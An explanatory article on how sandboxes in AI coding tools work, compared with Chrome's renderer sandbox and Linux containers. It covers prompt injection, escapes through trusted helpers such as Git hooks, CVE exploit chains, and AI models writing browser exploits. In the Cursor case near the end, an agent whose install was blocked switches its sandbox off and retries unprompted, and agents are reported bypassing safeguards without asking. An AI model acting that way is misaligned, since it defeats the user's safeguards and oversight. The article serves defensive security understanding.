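# Sandbox escape in AI coding tools, and how it differs from ordinary application sandbox bugs

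## What a sandbox does in an AI coding tool

An AI coding tool lets a language model read and edit a software project's files and run commands such as compilers and test suites. The model and the program around it together make up an agent. Many developers run the agent on their own computer under their own user account, where a program can normally read the developer's access keys, delete other projects and send data to any address on the internet. A sandbox reduces this access by enforcing limits on which files, programs, services and network addresses a process can use. The host is the machine outside those limits, including its user account and other programs. The workspace is the project folder in which the agent may write.

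Browsers and servers used sandboxes long before coding agents existed. Sandboxes are an awkward fit for coding tools because an agent has to run programs that nobody chose in advance, in a folder that the developer's editor, version control and build tools also read.

### From a proposed command to a running process

Suppose a developer has the sandbox switched on in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks why a test fails. The agent reads the README, a few source files and the test, and their text goes into the model's input. The model then proposes a command, such as the one that runs the project's test suite. The command has not run yet. It is only text, and the program around the model decides what to do with it.

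That program first compares the command with its permission rules, which can forbid the command, allow it, or have the program ask the user. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, this check looks at the command string and, in one mode, adds a second model's judgment of whether the command is safe. Both give limited evidence of what the command will do. For example, a test command runs whatever is in the project's test scripts, which can't be seen in the two or three words that start it.

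Claude Code then starts the command inside limits that the operating system enforces, and every process that the test suite launches inherits them. A test can write a report into the project folder, but it gets an error if it tries to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder, regardless of the command's name or the model's reason for running it. If a test tries to reach an internet host that the user has not yet allowed, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the user for permission. The output, including any errors, goes back to the model as more text, and the agent proposes its next step.

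A way to run commands outside the sandbox, with some kind of review, is an ordinary part of these tools. When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude may ask to run it again without them. In the tool's Manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", but if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A user or administrator can forbid such retries. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also lets its agent ask for more permission. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that the agent at first kept repeating blocked commands under the same limits. Cursor's engineers then showed the agent which limit had stopped it and, in certain cases, recommended that it ask for more permission.

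### What enforces the limits

On macOS, all four tools compared below can use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandboxing facility. A vendor writes a profile listing permitted and forbidden operations, and the system applies it to a command and everything the command starts. According to Haugland, Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome and other important programs still rely on it. Cursor considered and rejected three alternatives. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, which could have let programs written by the agent inherit Cursor's trusted status. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

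Linux has no single equivalent, so vendors assemble a sandbox from parts:

- Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a process inside namespaces, which give it a private view of the file system and, if the vendor wants, a private network with no connections.
- Landlock is a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system) through which a process gives up access to files, for itself and for its children.
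- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel.

Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, combines bubblewrap with seccomp. Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp and keeps bubblewrap as a fallback. As Haugland points out, a seccomp filter has no easy access to the path of the file a program is trying to open, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "this folder but not that file". Cursor therefore presents the workspace through an extra file-system layer, in which locked copies replace the files the user has told the agent to ignore. On Windows, Claude Code and Cursor use their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux under Windows, while Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

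A container goes further by giving a group of processes its own file tree, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can break that isolation. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can run in a container through Docker or Podman, and the cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates one workload, has its own kernel. Docker sells microVM sandboxes that run Claude Code, Codex and other agents.

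Network access usually needs a separate component, because a file-system sandbox cannot express a rule such as "may contact the package registry but nothing else". In Claude Code, this component is a proxy, a program that relays connections, running on the host outside the sandbox. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no route out, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against the user's lists, then connects or refuses. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, so it checks only the hostname the program supplies and cannot inspect what is sent afterwards. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, fail to connect even to a permitted host.

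Sandboxes also differ in how much of the tool they cover. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. Its built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead. Hooks (commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments) and local Model Context Protocol servers, which connect the agent to other software, run with the user's full access. A developer who wants all of this behind one boundary has to run the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

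### The default settings

The mechanisms overlap a good deal. The defaults differ more, and they decide what a developer who changes nothing is protected from.

| Tool | Is the sandbox on? | What a command can read | What it can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | Nearly the whole machine | Working folder, a temporary folder, folders the user has added | No domain open in advance |
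| Codex CLI | On | No general limit stated | Workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | On for shell commands that can run in it | The whole system | Workspace and temporary folders | A built-in list of developer sites |
| Gemini CLI (macOS profile) | The user enables it | Broad access | Project folder | Open |

With its sandbox off, Claude Code relies on permission rules and prompts. With it on, users can either have sandboxed commands approved automatically or keep the usual prompts, and the sandbox's limits are the same either way. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives two examples of files that stay readable under the sandbox's generous reading rule: the folder of SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, and the file of Amazon cloud credentials. Users can block access to these, but they have to do it themselves because there is no built-in list of credentials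 to block.

Codex CLI has the tightest default network setting of the four. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default preset in which the agent reads files, edits the workspace and runs routine commands without asking. It asks before editing anything outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. Codex recommends a read-only mode in folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to reverse. Web search is separate from the network access that commands use. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, though OpenAI still tells users to treat those results as untrusted.

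Cursor leaves fewer decisions to the user. Since May 2026 its recommended default has been a mode called Auto-review, which Cursor's *Run Modes* describes as a series of checks. Calls on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work there. The remaining calls go to a classifier, a smaller model that allows or blocks each one. If the agent still tries to proceed after a block, the user sees a prompt. Cursor says the classifier sometimes allows calls it should block and blocks calls it should allow. The sandbox's network list includes package registries and code hosts such as GitHub, so routine installations work without a prompt. In October 2026 Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before it reads outside the workspace, but the default still lets it read across the system. Under that default, the folder of SSH keys is always readable,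 according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile, which Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls "permissive-open", mainly restricts file writes and allows broad reading and network access. A sandboxed command can therefore read a file outside the project and send it to any host. Stricter profiles restrict reading, send traffic through a proxy, or do both.

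Anthropic says that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's control could send out SSH keys if it had no network limits, or tamper with the system to gain network access if it had no file limits. By that reasoning, a profile that restricts only writing protects the developer's files from damage but does little to keep them secret.

### Why vendors added sandboxes

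The older safeguard was to ask the user to approve every command. This may be safe for the first few commands, but people stop reading prompts that they almost always approve, and developers who run several agents at once have to switch between the agents' questions. Haugland calls the result approval fatigue. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the same reason for the sandbox in Codex, where routine work inside the boundary needs no confirmation, so the remaining prompts concern attempts to leave it.

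Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox in February 2026. It gives no method for these numbers. The 40% figure measures interruptions, so it is decent evidence that sandboxes save time, but it doesn't show whether users then read the remaining prompts more carefully, which the security argument requires.

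Allowlists of commands had also worked poorly. Cursor reported in *Agent Sandboxing*, its launch post for the feature, that broad entries gave agents more permission than it wanted. These entries included a shell, which can run anything, and the seemingly harmless file-search command "find". Cursor chose to restrict what commands could do instead of writing ever finer rules about which ones to trust. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks. In that review, users likewise had to choose between unrestricted file access and work that constantly stopped for approval.

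### Hostile text and the confinement problem

A mistaken agent can do damage without any attacker, for example by deleting the wrong database. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in something the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell which has authority. Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists READMEs, issue reports, dependencies, code comments, logs and web pages. An instruction hidden in any of these can lead the agent to run a command on the developer's machine. Rashidi distinguishes injection, which affects what the model decides, from the sandbox, which controls what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. An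 attacker who has persuaded the model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. Sandbox designers therefore have to plan for an agent that an attacker controls.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data on. The program could store the data and hand it over later, write it to a file that the program's owner can read, send a message, or encode the data in the bill for the service. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that an observer can read a signal from the changes in load. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, because they were not designed to carry information. He also concluded that if a confined program calls another program, the second must be either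 trustworthy or confined as well. A coding tool meets this condition only in part, because its agent may be confined, but the editor and the version-control system that process the agent's files usually are not.

### What counts as an escape

A sandbox escape is any effect outside the sandbox that its stated limits should have prevented, whether or not the enforcing mechanism itself broke. A command in Claude Code's default sandbox that reads the developer's SSH keys has not escaped, because the documented policy allows it to read them. If the same command changed the developer's shell startup file, it would have escaped. Two tools can therefore behave identically but only one has a vulnerability, if their stated limits differ.

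People use "escape" for quite different events. In the classic sense, a flaw in the enforcing mechanism (the kernel, Seatbelt or the code that builds the sandbox) lets a process do what the rules forbid, and the fix is made in that mechanism.

An agent can also get around a sandbox mechanism that works perfectly by using a trusted helper, a program outside the sandbox that acts on what the agent wrote or asked for, such as an editor extension, Git or Docker. Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar tested Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity editor. They found that in almost every case the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, just by writing something that a program on the host would later run, load or treat as safe. Pillar has an interest in this finding because it sells a product that watches for such handovers from agents to host programs, but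 several of the vendors fixed the flaws it reported.

Norm Hardy gave this pattern its name in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's example was a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. A user named the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy's remedy was to have whoever names a file also pass the program the right to use it, so that the program does not need to rely on its own authority. Editors and version-control systems do not generally work this way. They use the developer's full authority to act on files they find in the project,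 and most were built before an agent could have written those files.

Vendors respond by protecting particular files inside the workspace. Git, for instance, can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits a change, so a hook that an agent wrote inside the sandbox would later run outside it. Codex makes the project's Git folder read-only, and Cursor protects Git's hooks and configuration along with the settings of the Visual Studio Code editor. Claude Code's list is longer and includes shell startup files and the files that would make an ordinary folder look like a Git repository. These lists also include the agent's own settings, because a command that could edit them could widen its own access. Docker's microVM product instead lets the agent change every file in the workspace, including hooks.

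For writing, the typical coding sandbox therefore combines an allowlist of folders with a denylist inside them, which permits everything except what it lists. The denylist protects the host only if the vendor has thought of every file that some helper might act on, and if the sandbox recognises each file under all its names. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another path, can give a protected file a second path that is not on the denylist, so Claude Code on macOS denies the real location as well as the listed one.

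When a vendor accepts one of these failures as a vulnerability, the public record often includes a CVE number that identifies the flaw, a CWE entry for the type of weakness, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10.

Running a tool with its sandbox switched off is different from a sandbox escape, although incident reports can make the two look the same. A user who chooses Codex's "danger-full-access" mode or Cursor's "Run Everything" mode removes the limits that an escape would have to violate. This can be sensible, and OpenAI recommends full access inside a container when the container is the intended boundary. Rashidi reports that the rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, excluded attacks that depended on "unsafe or permission-less modes". Cases where the sandbox is off and the user hasn't noticed are harder to judge. By default, Claude Code runs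 commands without the sandbox on native Windows or when a required component is missing. A developer who needs the boundary has to change a setting so that the program refuses to start in those cases.

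## Chrome and the browsers inside coding tools

Browser makers faced the same problem before the makers of coding agents did. A browser runs JavaScript written by strangers on a machine that also holds the user's private files. In 2008 most browsers still did this in a single process with the user's full rights, so an attacker who exploited a serious bug anywhere in the browser could read those files or install malware. Google's Chrome, released that year, split the browser in two to limit what an attacker could gain from a bug in the parts that display pages and run JavaScript. Google builds Chrome on the open-source project Chromium, whose *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that flawless code is almost impossible in a program of that size.

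### Two processes and the messages between them

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes Chrome's two halves. The renderer reads a page's code, runs its JavaScript and produces a picture of the page. The browser process, which the paper calls the "browser kernel", manages the windows, address bar, cookies, saved passwords, downloads and network connection. It has the user's full authority, while the renderer runs in a sandbox, with roughly one renderer for each tab. The designers moved risky work into the renderer wherever they could. For example, the browser process sends a website's tab icon to a renderer for decoding and gets back plain pixels, because image decoders have a long history of bugs.

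According to Chromium's sandbox design document, the renderer on Windows gives up nearly all its rights before it handles any web content. Its token, which is the Windows record of a process's rights, fails almost every access check. Further restrictions stop it from starting other programs, using the clipboard or sending messages to other programs' windows. The designers assume that the renderer is running malicious code almost from the start. Some policy checks also run inside the renderer to save time, but they don't provide security because an attacker who controls the renderer could skip them.

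A renderer this restricted has to ask the browser process for almost everything, and the browser process decides on each request:

- For an upload, the browser process shows the file picker itself and treats the user's choice of a file as permission to upload that file.
- For a download, it writes only to the download folder and refuses certain file names that have a special meaning in Windows.
- It fetches ordinary web addresses for any renderer, but refuses most renderers' requests for "file" addresses, which point to the user's own disk. If the user opens a local page, a dedicated renderer displays it.

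Before Chrome's first public test version, the team learned that a hostile page could trick the renderer's XML parser into copying the contents of other addresses into the page. Barth and colleagues built a page that tried to copy a confidential file from the disk this way. The renderer passed the request on unchecked, but the browser process refused it under the rule about "file" addresses. The trick still worked against other websites, because the browser process could not tell such a request from an ordinary request for an image.

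That was consistent with the stated limits of the 2008 sandbox. The design aimed to prevent attackers from installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs and stealing files. It did not protect one website from another once an attacker controlled a renderer, so the attacker could take the cookies for every site without escaping the sandbox.

To estimate how much the split would help, Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008, and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have contained the damage. Eleven would have been in the browser process, and they could not classify the other five. In eight of the eleven, the browser had passed badly checked input to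 the operating system. A bigger sandbox would not have prevented those eight, because some part of the browser must eventually make the call to the operating system. All three researchers did this work as Google employees. A count of old bugs in other browsers also can't show where attackers would look once the sandbox existed, but the eight cases were good reason to worry about the browser process.

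### How a web page reaches the host

An attacker usually needs at least two bugs to get past this design. The first is typically a memory error in the renderer, such as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who fills that memory with chosen data can change what the program does next and run their own code in the renderer. That code still cannot open the user's files or start a program. To get further, it can exploit a second bug, either in how the browser process handles messages from the renderer or in the operating system's kernel.

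An early public example came from Pwnium, a contest that Google held in March 2012 with prizes for complete Chrome exploits. A contestant known as Pinkie Pie chained six bugs to take over Chrome's graphics process, which had a looser sandbox than the renderer, and then impersonate the page that manages Chrome's extensions. The browser process, a confused deputy like the compiler in Hardy's example, accepted the messages as genuine and installed an extension with a plug-in. Plug-ins ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, a weakness that Barth and colleagues had acknowledged four years earlier.

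In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky found attackers using a Chrome sandbox escape, CVE-2025-2783, against Russian media organisations, universities and government bodies. Staff only had to click a link in an email. The escape depended on a leaked handle. A handle is a reference through which a Windows process uses something the system has already opened, such as a file. Chrome's browser process opens nearly all the resources a renderer needs and passes it the handles. Windows also has a special handle value that means "the current thread" to whichever process uses it. Chrome's messaging code did not filter out this value when a renderer sent it, so the browser process turned it into a real handle to one of its own threads. The attacker's code in the renderer could then take over that thread. Google fixed the flaw the same month.

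In both cases the decisive flaw was in the privileged process. Kernel bugs instead undermine the enforcement itself. Chromium's design document lists them as a limit of the approach, since Windows offers no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. Chrome reduces the exposure by blocking the renderer's calls to win32k, a large part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics. The document also warns that antivirus products sometimes load their own code into the sandboxed process, which may make escape possible.

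### AI and the cost of a chain

Writing a full exploit chain used to take specialists who knew both memory corruption and the browser's internals. In March 2026 AI models were still poor at it. Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of Firefox bugs that the company had already reported to Mozilla. The model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

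A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a repeat of the test with Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The model produced 181 working exploits. These attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, which is the first step in an exploit chain, so they give little evidence of whether the model can escape a sandbox. Separately, the paper reported that the model chained four vulnerabilities in an unnamed browser to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Carlini and colleagues had found were still unpatched, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

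The evidence improved in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes a complete attack on Chrome by an unreleased model. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) sets out its four steps:

1. A bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, corrupts memory in the renderer.
2. A second bug defeats V8's memory sandbox, an extra barrier inside the renderer that limits the damage from such corruption. The attacker now controls the renderer.
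3. A timing error in CacheStorage, a feature that keeps web content for later use, lets the attacker read memory that belongs to the browser process and work out its layout.
4. A use-after-free in FedCM, a login feature, lets the attacker run code outside the sandbox.

Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the demonstration opened the Calculator app on a Mac with a standard copy of Chrome as soon as the page loaded. Anthropic also says that Google assigned 62 CVE numbers to its Chrome findings and had patched them all by Chrome 156. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, and 21 could help an attacker take over a renderer.

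Google's release notes for that version credit Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" with several of the bugs, as IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* points out. This is good evidence that the model helped find real flaws, but how much human help it needed is less certain. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that the results are the company's own and that the model is not public, so the report includes no independent replication.

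The model's attack on Safari disabled the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data, but did not reach the host. It let a hostile page read the user's cookies and browsing history and send requests to other sites as the logged-in user. Chromium's designers excluded this kind of damage from their sandbox's goals in 2008, but for a developer who is logged in to a code host and a cloud console, it may be as harmful as stealing a file.

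Defenders can use the same models. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Defenders can now find bugs faster than they can check the reports, write the patches and get them to users. The last step is especially slow for programs that bundle their own copy of a browser.

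Many desktop apps do this, including Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a security researcher used Claude Opus to attack the copy of Chrome inside the chat app Discord, which was nine major versions out of date. Getting a working exploit took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of human help. Discord's main window had no sandbox, so two bugs were enough. On the same machine, Cursor contained Chrome 142 and Claude Desktop contained Chrome 146, both with the sandbox on. Both copies had publicly known sandbox-escape flaws, but the researcher lost patience before getting Claude to exploit one. The experiment therefore measures the cost of attacking an outdated browser without a sandbox, and only suggests that attacking the coding tools would cost more.

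### Three browser rules in five coding assistants

An embedded browser can also let a page out without any memory error. Coding assistants include one so that the agent can preview the site it is building, read documentation or click through an interface. In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, published tests of five such browsers. It asked whether they kept three rules that ordinary browsers keep:

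- A web page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser itself decides what the address bar shows.

Each product broke one of them, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Forever named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that users trust as they would a real one.

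| Product | What a page or local file could do | Cause | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get a command run | Pages could put text into the agent's input | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Fake the address bar | The app accepted the address a page gave for itself | Fixed on October 13 |
| Codex | Read any file | No folder limit on local pages | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read any file | The folder limit missed background scripts | Not fixed |
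| Claude Desktop | Read any file | The folder limit missed background scripts | No public notice of a fix |

The file-reading attack starts with a project that looks like an ordinary financial report. When the developer asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant follows the README and offers a link to a page in the project folder. One click opens the page in the embedded browser, where its script reads files across the disk and sends them to the attacker. On Forever's test machine, the script collected SSH keys, access tokens for a package registry and private configuration files. The agent's command sandbox didn't stop the attack because the page ran in the app's own browser, not in a shell command.

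Chromium's designers limited web pages' access to local files in 2008 by making the browser process refuse most requests for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, explains how newer products allowed that access again. In Codex, a local page could request any file on the disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder but applied the check only to the page's main document, so web workers, which are scripts a page can run in the background, were exempt. The sandboxes around shell commands avoid this mistake because child processes inherit the limits.

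Microsoft declined the VS Code report, while OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that it was working on a fix for Codex. Cornelißen checked the two products' release notes from October 28 and 29 and found no matching fix.

The Copilot flaw was less direct. The app checked only that the text a page supplied looked like a web address, so Forever could show GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form. The false address also appeared in the agent's list of open tabs. GitHub found and fixed the flaw before Forever reported it.

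Similar failures have occurred in ordinary browsers with an agent added. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that weak separation between the agent and the websites it visited allowed attacks that leaked data from one site to another. These attacks resembled ones that web developers had spent years learning to prevent.

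Cursor's case went furthest, because the page got a program to run on the host. Cursor's embedded browser gave every web page an interface for passing content to the agent. Forever's test page showed a harmless-looking "Start setup" button, with a command to install a software package hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one press of Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to, and the package's installation script opened the Calculator app. The attack's success depends on which model the agent uses, and it does not work every time.

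The sandbox enforced its rules in that run, but the agent stopped using it. Chrome's renderer cannot do this, because the browser process sets the renderer's rules before it starts and cannot change them while it runs. Closing Cursor's page interface stops a web page from reaching the agent by that route, but hostile text in a README could still lead an agent to try a command, have it blocked, and retry it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Help Net Security that in a separate study of downloads his team had seen agents bypass their safeguards in the same way, without asking permission.

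## Containers and the shared Linux kernel

Servers run a far wider range of programs than a browser tab does, and Linux servers usually keep those programs apart with containers. A container consists of ordinary processes under extra kernel rules and an image that supplies the files they use as their disk.

### What separates a container from its host

Four Linux features do most of the work:

- Namespaces, which bubblewrap also uses, separate the container's files, network connections, user accounts and processes from the host's.
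- Control groups cap the memory and processor time that the container can use. They stop one container from starving its neighbours, but they don't hide anything.
- Capabilities divide the authority of root, the administrator account, into separate rights. A container normally starts with most of them removed, so root inside it cannot load code into the kernel or mount the host's disks.
- A seccomp filter blocks system calls that containers rarely need. Docker disables around 44 by default and leaves a few hundred available.

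Many systems add a security module such as AppArmor or SELinux, which checks each process against an additional policy. Administrators can also set up a user namespace that maps root inside the container to an ordinary account outside it. This weakens or blocks several of the attacks below, but Docker Engine does not turn it on by default.

The shared kernel enforces all these rules, so a single kernel bug can defeat them all. The rules also depend on the privileged program that sets them up before untrusted code starts, and whoever configures the container can switch them off.

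### Flaws in runc

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across many machines) usually use a program called runc to set up containers (CNCF, *runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025). Runc normally runs as root on the host.

Sarai (2019), a runc maintainer, reported in *CVE-2019-5736* that a malicious container could overwrite the runc program. To start a command in a container, runc briefly becomes a process inside it. Code already in the container could then reach runc's program file on the host and replace it with the attacker's version, which would run as root. The victim only had to start a container from a hostile image, or run any command in a container that the attacker had already altered. Docker's default AppArmor policy did not stop this, but a correctly configured user namespace did. The fix made runc work from a copy of itself, so the container had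 no access to the original.

The runc bug CVE-2024-21626, nicknamed "Leaky Vessels", resembles the leaked handle in Chrome. A file descriptor is the Linux counterpart of a Windows handle, and runc still had one open for a host directory when it set the container's working directory. A hostile image could use the leaked descriptor to set that working directory to a folder on the host. The container's process then started in that folder and could reach the host's files, as GCVE's *GHSA-XR7R-F8XQ-VFVV* (2024) describes. The advisory *runc* (Sarai, 2024) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6. The patches close unneeded descriptors earlier and check that the working directory is inside the container.

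*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws that November. Linux presents many kernel settings as files in a folder called "/proc". One of these files names a program that the kernel runs on the host, with full privileges, whenever another program crashes. A container that can write to that file can therefore run code on the host, so runc has to protect the file.

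- **CVE-2025-31133:** runc hides sensitive files by covering them with the container's "/dev/null", a device that is always empty. It did not check that "/dev/null" was still that device. An attacker who replaced it with a symbolic link could make runc open up a dangerous file instead.
- **CVE-2025-52565:** runc made the same mistake when it set up the container's console.
- **CVE-2025-52881:** An attacker could redirect runc's own writes to "/proc". One of those writes applies the AppArmor or SELinux label, so this flaw could also remove a defence that might have stopped the other two.

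Building an image from a hostile Dockerfile, the file of build instructions that many software projects include, was enough to trigger the flaws. This matters for coding agents because they often build a stranger's project to test it. Sarai scored each flaw 7.3 considering runc alone, and expected a much higher score for Docker or Kubernetes. The maintainers already knew that attacks like those using the third flaw were possible and had discussed them at conferences, but someone reported the flaw before they had finished a broader fix. The maintainers then checked every place where runc writes to a file.

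Even so, a related mistake turned up in June 2026. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes how an image with a symbolic link in place of its "/dev" folder could make runc delete or create a few files on the host. Its severity score was only 3.3 because the possible file names were fixed and mostly harmless. Docker users were not exposed because Docker covers that folder with its own layer.

Apart from the leaked descriptor, these flaws make runc a confused deputy that uses root's authority on files and paths the attacker can influence. The 2026 patch makes runc open a file once and keep using that reference, because the path might point to a different file the second time runc looks it up.

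Not everyone counts such bugs as vulnerabilities. According to Sarai, the container system LXC appears to have had similar bugs in 2025, but its policy is that containers without user namespaces are insecure anyway.

### Copy Fail

In April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, a kernel bug that lets any ordinary user of a Linux machine become root. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to version 4.14 of the kernel, from 2017. Theori's AI-based code scanner found it in about an hour, according to Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, and one short script worked unchanged on all four Linux distributions the team tested. Unlike most kernel exploits, the script doesn't depend on lucky timing or on details of one kernel version.

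Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. Copy Fail lets an attacker change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they can read. The fault was in AF_ALG, an interface that lets programs use the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. A 2017 change made it process data in place to avoid extra copying. This was safe only if the code wrote to disposable memory, but a program could pass it part of the page cache instead. The fix undoes the 2017 change.

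Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that namespaces do not help here because no container has its own page cache. Containers built on the same base image often share one stored copy of its files. Normally, when a container changes such a file, the kernel first gives it a private copy. Copy Fail skips that step, so the change reaches every container on the machine that reads the same stored file. An attacker could alter a Python module that someone else's service is about to load. The file on disk stays the same, so a scanner that checks the disk does not detect the change.

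Im also used Copy Fail to get from a container to root on the host, by exploiting a change to runc's fix for the 2019 flaw. The original fix copied runc into memory before each run, but a later version saved memory by giving every container read-only access to the host's own runc file. Copy Fail needs only read access, so Im could change the cached runc from inside a container, and the host ran the changed version the next time it needed runc. Im demonstrated the attack by taking over a machine in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

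Attackers quickly exploited the bug. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on May 1 that a working exploit was circulating. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited the same day, according to SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026).

Machines that could not install the new kernel immediately needed to block AF_ALG, which was hard to do precisely with a seccomp filter. An older system call, "socketcall", handles many kinds of network request under one number, and seccomp cannot tell them apart. Docker first blocked the whole call, which broke compatibility with 32-bit programs, and then replaced that rule with an AppArmor rule that blocks only AF_ALG. The new rule does not protect systems without AppArmor. A kernel developer wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that AF_ALG exposes "basically everything" to unprivileged programs and that very few programs need it. AF_ALG's maintainer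 has since accepted a patch that marks it as deprecated, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026).

Xint Code puts "agent sandboxes" on shared servers among the systems to patch first and ranks single-user laptops lowest, since an attacker must already be running code there. That ranking is too low for a laptop with a coding agent, because prompt injection can get an attacker's code running there. Bubblewrap and Landlock also rely on the host's kernel, and most of the coding tools described earlier let commands read nearly every file on the machine. On an unpatched Linux laptop, an attacker could target any of those files unless the tool's sandbox blocks AF_ALG.

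### Privileged containers

Docker's privileged mode restores all of root's capabilities, gives the container access to the host's devices and turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor restrictions. Root in such a container can mount the host's disk and edit any file on it. This is not a sandbox escape, because the person who started the container granted that access, as with a coding tool's full-access mode.

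People use this mode to manage hardware or run Docker inside a container, for example. Narrower settings can be just as dangerous. Code in a container with access to Docker's control socket, for instance, can use it to start another container with any access the code specifies.

A privileged container can also let an attacker use a flaw elsewhere to take over the host. On Talos Linux, a system made for Kubernetes, an attacker in an ordinary container could use Copy Fail to alter a program inside a privileged one, according to Miggo's *GHSA m38g vww2 mvgx*. That program would then run the attacker's code with access to the host. Im describes a similar risk from the monitoring and storage programs that many Kubernetes operators run on every machine, because these often have some of the host's folders mounted.

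### Two services that run AI-written code

Terrarium and the Python interpreter in Microsoft 365 Copilot are code runners rather than coding tools. An assistant writes a short program, perhaps to analyse a spreadsheet, and the service runs it on a server and returns the result. No developer's editor or Git repository sits outside the sandbox, but the container problems are the same as in coding tools.

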